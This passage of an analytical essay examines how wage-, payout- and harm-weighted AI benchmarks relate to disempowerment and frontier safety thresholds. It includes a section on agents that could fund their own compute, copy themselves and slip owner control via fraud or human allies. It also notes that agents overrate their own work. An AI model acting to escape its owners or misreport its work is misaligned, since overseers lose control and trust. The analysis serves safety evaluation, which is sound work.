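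Another objection is that progress in AI might stall. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted progress as an assumption shared by the accounts it criticizes, including Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment*. If progress stalled while important work still required people, those people would keep some bargaining power. Governments could also keep humans in certain roles, such as judges and army officers, even if AI were cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such decisions would survive international competition.

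A wage-weighted benchmark score roughly estimates the share of wages that AI could automate. That share is relevant to this risk because wages are the source of most people's spending power and much of the state's tax revenue, but the score covers only work that people already do. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output, of which 60 go to workers, and then AI companies add another 100 units in new activities. Labor's share of income falls from 60% to 30%, although no one has lost a job or taken a pay cut. The benchmark score does not change, because it doesn't include the new activities. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their influence over the economy.

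Wages are also a poor measure of who is in control. The US wage survey leaves out the military, so a score weighted by that survey would not change if AI replaced every soldier. Legal occupations account for only 1.7% of wages, yet they include the judges who interpret the law. Conversely, AI could do 40% of paid work, most of it routine, while people still made every important decision.

Control of key functions therefore matters more to the political part of the argument than the share of wages automated. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, and AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labor and capital. These figures would describe what has already happened, whereas a benchmark can show in advance what AI is able to do. The wage bill is still a reasonable weight for the economic part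 because it gives an early indication of how much income and tax revenue could move away from workers.

### Agents that pay for their own operation

An AI agent runs on computing power that someone has to pay for, so its owner can stop it simply by not paying. But an agent that earned more than it cost to run could rent its own computers and use the surplus to run more copies of itself. Kulveit and colleagues mention the possibility that some AI systems may in effect own themselves.

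The relevant quantity here is net income:

average net income per project = success rate × payout − running cost

The median project on the Remote Labor Index paid $200. In the July 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety let agents spend up to $50 per project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5. If an agent spent its full budget on every $200 project, it would need to succeed on 25% of them to break even with a $50 budget, and on 75% with a $150 budget.

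The table shows average net income at the median price of $200 and at the mean of about $600, assuming that agents spend their whole budget and do equally well on cheap and expensive projects. It includes Fable 5.2 at both budgets to show how much cost matters.

| Agent | Automation rate | Cost per project | Net income at $200 | Net income at $600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | −$33 | $0 |
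| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | −$118 | −$55 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $50 | +$33 | +$198 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $150 | −$67 | +$98 |

Multiplying a payout-weighted score by the mean project price gives the average income per project for an agent that attempts every project. Payout weights are therefore best suited to assessing whether an agent could fund itself. To break even on the whole set, an agent needs to earn 8.3% of the total payout at a cost of $50 per project, or 25% at $150. If Fable 5.2's completed projects were worth 30% of the total, it would make an average profit of $30 per project at the higher cost.

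Actual costs were lower, and an agent could also do better by choosing its projects. If Fable 5 could tell in advance which $200 projects it would complete, it could take only those and make at least $50 on each. But agents tend to overrate their own work, which makes it hard for them to choose well.

The benchmark leaves out most of what would stop an agent from making a profit from freelance work. Manus earned $1,720 in the first round from six of the 240 projects. If its attempts cost the average of $2.34, it would have spent about $560 and made a profit of about $1,160. But it would also have delivered unacceptable work to 234 clients. No freelance platform would tolerate that for long, and bad reviews would deter new clients.

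Competition would reduce the income further. At a success rate of 41.3%, an agent that costs $50 per attempt costs about $121 per completed project. If many people ran similar agents, they would undercut one another until the price of these projects fell toward $121 and the profit disappeared. Demand would also limit income, because a few hundred clients can't provide enough paid work for a thousand copies of an agent.

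An agent would also need a way to receive and spend money. Freelance platforms and banks generally want to know who their customers are, and an AI system can't sign a contract in its own name. It could work through a person or a company, but that person or company could take the money or close the account. The agent might get around this obstacle through fraud or with help from a human partner who wanted it to be independent, but neither would affect its score on a freelance benchmark.

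A simulated business can test some of the missing skills. Vending-Bench, released by Andon Labs in 2025, puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine business with starting cash and a daily fee. The agent orders stock and sets prices, and its score is the value of the business at the end. The score is already an amount of money, so no one has to choose weights. Vending-Bench includes demand and running expenses, which the Remote Labor Index leaves out, but it covers only one kind of business, and simulated customers and suppliers may be easier to deal with than real ones.

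## Risks concentrated in small occupations, and weighting by possible harm

An agent that has to pay for its own computers needs income, and payouts are a sensible way to measure it. Income matters much less if an agent can break into a hospital's network or help someone grow a dangerous virus, because the wages those skills would earn in an ordinary job have little to do with the damage they could cause.

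Few people have such skills, so total wages and headcount both give their occupations very little weight, and an agent could become expert in one of them without visibly changing its score. This scarcity is also part of the reason for concern. Until now, anyone planning an attack has had to learn the skill or recruit one of the few people who have it. An AI model with the skill can run in thousands of copies, so the number of human specialists won't limit how much of their expertise is available.

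### Three small occupations

Information security analysts protect computer systems, computer and information research scientists include some of the people who develop AI, and microbiologists study bacteria and viruses. The table shows how much of the US economy these occupations make up, calculated from Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for May 2025.

| Occupation | Workers | Mean annual pay | Share of jobs | Share of wages |
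|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information security analysts | 190,650 | $132,510 | 0.123% | 0.233% |
| Computer and information research scientists | 37,200 | $153,930 | 0.024% | 0.053% |
| Microbiologists | 18,940 | $97,600 | 0.012% | 0.017% |
| All three | 246,790 | $133,060 | 0.159% | 0.303% |

A change in one occupation's result moves a weighted score by that change multiplied by the occupation's share of the weight. If an agent went from 0% to 100% on microbiologists' work and made no progress elsewhere, its wage-bill score would rise by 0.017 points and its employment score by 0.012. General and operations managers earn 4.4% of all wages, so an improvement of 0.4 points on their tasks would raise the wage-bill score by the same amount. An agent that went from 0% to 100% on all three occupations would gain only 0.3 points.

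Equal weights make such a change easier to see. In a benchmark of 44 equally weighted occupations, mastering microbiology would add 1/44 of the total score, or 2.3 points, which is 133 times its effect on the wage-bill score. That is still less than the margin of error for GDPval's full set, and a bad result in another occupation could cancel it out.

Choosing slightly different occupations doesn't raise their share of wages much. Adding 33,830 biochemists and biophysicists to the microbiologists brings the biologists' share to only 0.06%. The share for AI research is harder to estimate, because software developers do much of that work. Software developers earn 2.3% of all wages, but most of them don't work on AI, and the wage data don't list those who do separately.

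GDPval, which took up to five occupations from each sector, includes none of the three. Information security analysts earn about $25 billion in total, far less than the fifth-placed occupation in professional services, the sector that covers computer consulting and research laboratories. That total would have been enough to make the list in government, where fifth-placed recreation workers earn $11.5 billion. Microbiologists earn about $1.85 billion, roughly as much as concierges, who made the list in real estate.

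Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, are perhaps the closest legal counterpart to criminal hackers. They are even harder to include. The wage data have no separate figure for them and count them under "Computer Occupations, All Other", a group of 435,370 people and one of the catch-all categories that Patwardhan and colleagues dropped.

### Thresholds for each field

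AI developers' safety policies instead set a separate threshold for each dangerous field. A model that crosses any of these thresholds needs stronger protections, however it performs on other work.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI development). According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches High in AI self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as an excellent mid-career research engineer assisting each of them would.

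*Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives OpenAI's five criteria for deciding which risks to track: a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to undo. The criteria do not include how many people work in the field or how much they are paid.

Anthropic's policy also has thresholds for particular fields. In version 3.3 of the policy, from May, Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for producing new chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for AI research is a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning that AI capabilities advance as much in one year as they did in two between 2018 and 2024. An earlier version could be read as a doubling of researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress much less, so Anthropic rewrote the definition to rule out that reading.

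Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and machine learning research. DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could contribute to a disaster, then sets the threshold at the smallest set of capabilities the model would need. It also sets a lower "alert threshold" so that it can prepare before a model becomes dangerous.

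Such policies are common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies and lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share.

A recent case shows why a company might prefer thresholds to an average. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, which is above High. Partly for this reason, it paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release next and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

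OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with additional safeguards and confirmed that it was the company's first model at the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Information security analysts earn 0.23% of US wages, so a wage-weighted score would have risen by less than a quarter of a point even if Astra had gone from knowing nothing about their work to mastering all of it.

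### SWE-Lancer as a safety test

OpenAI has also used SWE-Lancer, a benchmark with dollar values, in its safety work. For the corrected results of July 2025, *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) refers readers to a code repository named "preparedness" and to OpenAI's system cards, the testing and safety reports it publishes with new models. Of the three categories in the Preparedness Framework, SWE-Lancer is most relevant to AI self-improvement, because developing AI takes a lot of programming.

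The money a model earns on SWE-Lancer is hard to relate to that risk. OpenAI's threshold depends on how much a model helps AI researchers, and no sum earned by fixing Expensify's app corresponds to that level of help. A $50 repair might take the same skill as finding a fault in the code that trains a model, and a $32,000 feature might be long but routine work.

The results for o3 show how measuring capability in dollars could mislead a safety assessor. The browsing version solved more tasks than the version OpenAI planned to release, but earned less. OpenAI had not trained the browsing version to refuse harmful requests, so it gives a better idea of what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. An assessor who looked only at earnings would have considered it the less capable version.

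SWE-Lancer is more useful for ruling danger out than for detecting it. A model that can't fix bugs in an app is unlikely to replace a good research engineer, but one that can may still be poor at choosing experiments or interpreting the results. The best models now score above 80%, so the benchmark can no longer be used to rule out much. Anthropic had similar trouble with its own tests in February 2026, when it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold but said that ruling this out had become harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

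### Other ways to combine the results

A designer who still wants one number could use harm weights, which depend on how much damage competence in a domain could do. A simple definition is

harm weight = probability × severity

Here, probability means the chance that someone would use full competence in the domain to cause serious harm within a year, and severity means the damage they would do. The table applies this to the invented economy from the start, where the agent succeeds on 30% of A's tasks, 70% of B's and 90% of C's. The probabilities and severities are also invented.

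| Occupation | Probability | Severity | Harm weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | 2% |
| B | 2% | $20 billion | $0.4 billion | 8% |
| C | 1% | $450 billion | $4.5 billion | 90% |

The harm-weighted score is 2% × 30 + 8% × 70 + 90% × 90, or about 87%. The same agent scored 49% with wage-bill weights and 38% with employment weights, because occupation C has few workers.

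A weighted average hides the total amount of danger, however. If every severity were ten times as large, the score would still be 87%. For decisions about safeguards, it is better to add up the expected damage without dividing by the total weight:

expected damage = 0.1 × 30% + 0.4 × 70% + 4.5 × 90% = $4.36 billion a year

Even weighting by possible harm assumes that damage rises in proportion to success. An agent that completes half the steps of an attack may do no damage, and a small improvement could then lead to a large increase in damage.

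If competence in any one domain is enough to cause a disaster, the maximum is a better summary than an average:

score = max(30%, 70%, 90%) = 90%

The maximum doesn't require any estimates of probability or severity, but the designer has to limit it to dangerous domains. Otherwise an agent could get an alarming score by excelling at a harmless occupation such as concierge. The maximum is also sensitive to luck. Suppose a benchmark has 44 occupations with five tasks each, and an agent has an even chance of completing each task. The chance that it completes all five tasks in a given occupation is 1 in 32, so the chance that it does so in at least one of the 44 is 1 − (31/32)^44, or about 75%. If it does, the maximum is 100%, even though the agent succeeds only about half the time overall. Each dangerous domain therefore needs far more than five tasks.

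Some harmful projects require several skills at once. If a project needs the skills of all three occupations, the weakest one limits the agent:

score = min(30%, 70%, 90%) = 30%

The minimum is an upper limit on the chance that every part succeeds in a single attempt. If the three successes were independent, the chance would be 30% × 70% × 90%, or 19%. But a low minimum can be falsely reassuring, because an attacker may be able to try again. With five independent attempts, the agent's chance of succeeding at least once on a task from A would be 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. An attacker who already knows how to do A's part would need the agent only for B and C, where the minimum is 70%.

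Designers can combine the two rules. They would list the harmful projects they worry about, find the agent's weakest necessary skill for each one, and report the highest of these results:

score = max over projects of (min over the skills each project needs)

If one project needs A and C and another needs B and C, the minimums are 30% and 70%, so the score is 70%. Google DeepMind's search for the smallest set of capabilities needed for severe harm follows a similar logic.

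The choice of rule can change which agent looks more dangerous. The second agent from the invented economy, which succeeds on half the tasks in every occupation, scores 50% under both the maximum and the minimum. The first agent scores 90% under the maximum and 30% under the minimum, so it looks more dangerous than the second only under the maximum.

Separate thresholds avoid a combined score altogether. The designer chooses a limit for each domain and raises an alarm if

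rᵢ ≥ tᵢ for any domain i

With limits of 95% for A, 80% for B and 60% for C, the first agent sets off an alarm only in C. Adding a hundred harmless occupations to the benchmark would dilute an average but not change this result.

### Nobody publishes harm weights

Anyone can download wage weights, but there is no equivalent source for harm weights. The most important harm weights concern events that have rarely or never happened. There are records of losses from cyberattacks, but the annual probability of an AI-assisted pandemic can't be calculated from past cases.

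Guesses at the chance of a disaster could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. If the chance for occupation C were 0.01% a year instead of 1%, C's share of the harm weight would drop from 90% to 8%, and the agent's score would drop from 87% to 64%. The expected damage would fall from $4.36 billion to about $350 million. A company that chose its own weights could make its model look much safer without changing it.

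The probabilities also depend on the precautions people take. Better safeguards make misuse less likely even if the model is just as capable, and hospitals that repair their software face less risk. An agent that can find security flaws can also help owners fix them before an attacker uses them. A weight for cybersecurity would have to account for both attack and defense, and the balance between them could change from month to month.

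Wage data are far more precise than estimates of harm, but they are of little use to someone deciding whether to release a model, because they don't measure the harm it could do. Rough harm estimates can be enough for that decision if every value in the plausible range leads to the same conclusion.

Setting thresholds takes less information than setting weights. A company can set a limit for biology without deciding how many cyberattacks are as bad as one epidemic, but it still has to decide which fields to include and where to set each limit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not among the three fields in its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

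### Do abilities rise together?

Defenders of broad economic scores can reasonably reply that a model improving at law, accounting and engineering is probably also improving at cybersecurity and biology, because all of these fields draw on reasoning, planning and tool use. If this shared influence, which statisticians call a common factor, is strong enough, even an average that leaves out microbiology could indicate that a model has become dangerous.

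Over the past year, the best scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index rose sharply, and OpenAI released its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. This is some evidence that economic and dangerous abilities increase together.

Even if progress is common across occupations, it is still unclear which score means danger. When OpenAI announced in August that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities, the best published results were 84.9% on GDPval and 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index. The GDPval result suggested that AI could match experts on most office tasks, while the Remote Labor Index result suggested that it could complete fewer than one freelance project in six. People had not agreed on a warning level for either benchmark.

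Models with low economic scores have also raised serious concern. Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 4.2% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, yet Anthropic already found it hard to rule out that the model had crossed the company's AI research threshold. GPT-6 Astra completed 20.8% of the projects, about half as many as Claude Fable 5.2, but it had reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, so cyberattacks became a serious concern before agents could complete most freelance work.

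Results can vary across occupations and still be consistent with the common-factor argument. Patwardhan and colleagues found that every model had a low win rate in some occupations, while several came close to matching experts in others. If the gaps between occupations were the same for every model, a model's average score could still predict its score in each occupation. For example, if cybersecurity scores were always 20 points above the average, a researcher could add 20 points to a model's average to predict its cybersecurity score.

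The argument is weaker when the gaps differ between models. On GDPval, GPT-5 did better than Claude Opus 4.1 on plain text and worse on other formats. Developers can also train a model for a particular field. OpenAI's August announcement mentions separate "cyber models", and such a model could be dangerous even if it were not very good at bookkeeping. A company could also remove hazardous biology from the training data, leaving a model that is strong overall but weak in biology.

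Even a strong correlation leaves plenty of room for surprises. Suppose broad scores and cybersecurity scores both follow bell curves across models, with a correlation of ρ. Among models with the same broad score, the spread of cybersecurity scores is then

remaining spread = √(1 − ρ²) × original spread

With a correlation of 0.9, the remaining spread is 44% of the original. If the danger threshold is one standard deviation above the average model, a model whose broad score is half a standard deviation above average has about a 10% chance of exceeding it, or about 18% if the correlation is 0.7. Both chances are high for a risk as serious as a major cyberattack.

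A broad score is more useful for deciding when to test a model more closely. Google DeepMind uses results on general benchmarks, among other information, to judge whether a new version of a model has improved enough to need another full assessment of dangerous capabilities. A false alarm then leads to some extra testing. This isn't a reason to use dollar weights, though, because they make an average less precise without making it more relevant to biology or cybersecurity.

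### Dollar weights ignore the cost of failure

Agents can do harm by failing at a task as well as by succeeding, and a dollar-weighted score ignores both kinds of harm. An agent that recommends a fatal dose of medicine gets no credit for the task, the same as an agent that hands in a blank page.

Patwardhan and colleagues measured how bad GPT-5's failures were. They took a subset of its GDPval deliverables that had lost to a human expert's work and asked other experts in the same occupations to rate them. About 3% of the failures were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, for example a wrong diagnosis, a recommendation to commit fraud or an insult to a customer. Another 26% or so were unusable. Roughly half were acceptable but worse than the human's work, and in 23% of ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better.

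GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. If the rated failures were typical, at most 3% of those losses were catastrophic, or about 1.8% of all its deliverables (one in 55).

An expert's time on a GDPval task costs $361 on average, so by a rough calculation, a model that wins 39% of the time saves about $141 per task if nobody checks its work. With catastrophic errors in 1.8% of deliverables, those savings disappear once the average catastrophic error costs about $7,700. A wrong diagnosis could cost far more than that, though insulting a customer might cost less. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their savings estimates leave out catastrophic mistakes, which can be disproportionately expensive in some fields.

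The price of a task is a poor measure of the harm a mistake could cause. A nurse might need only ten minutes to write down a patient's allergies, but an omission could kill the patient. Mistakes in a market report that took a consultant two weeks to write might harm no one if the report goes unread. Weighting tasks by dollar value would still give the report far more influence on the score.

Harm weights can't fix this just by giving nursing more weight, because misuse and mistakes respond to competence in opposite ways. For an agent that succeeds on a fraction r of the tasks in a domain,

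expected harm = r × harm from misuse + (1 − r) × harm from failure

As r rises, the first term grows and the second shrinks. The second term is probably much larger in nursing, so improving the agent makes it safer there. In work with dangerous viruses, the first term may be larger, in which case improving the agent makes it more dangerous. A single harm-weighted average covering both kinds of work could therefore rise either because hospitals had become safer or because a biological attack had become easier.
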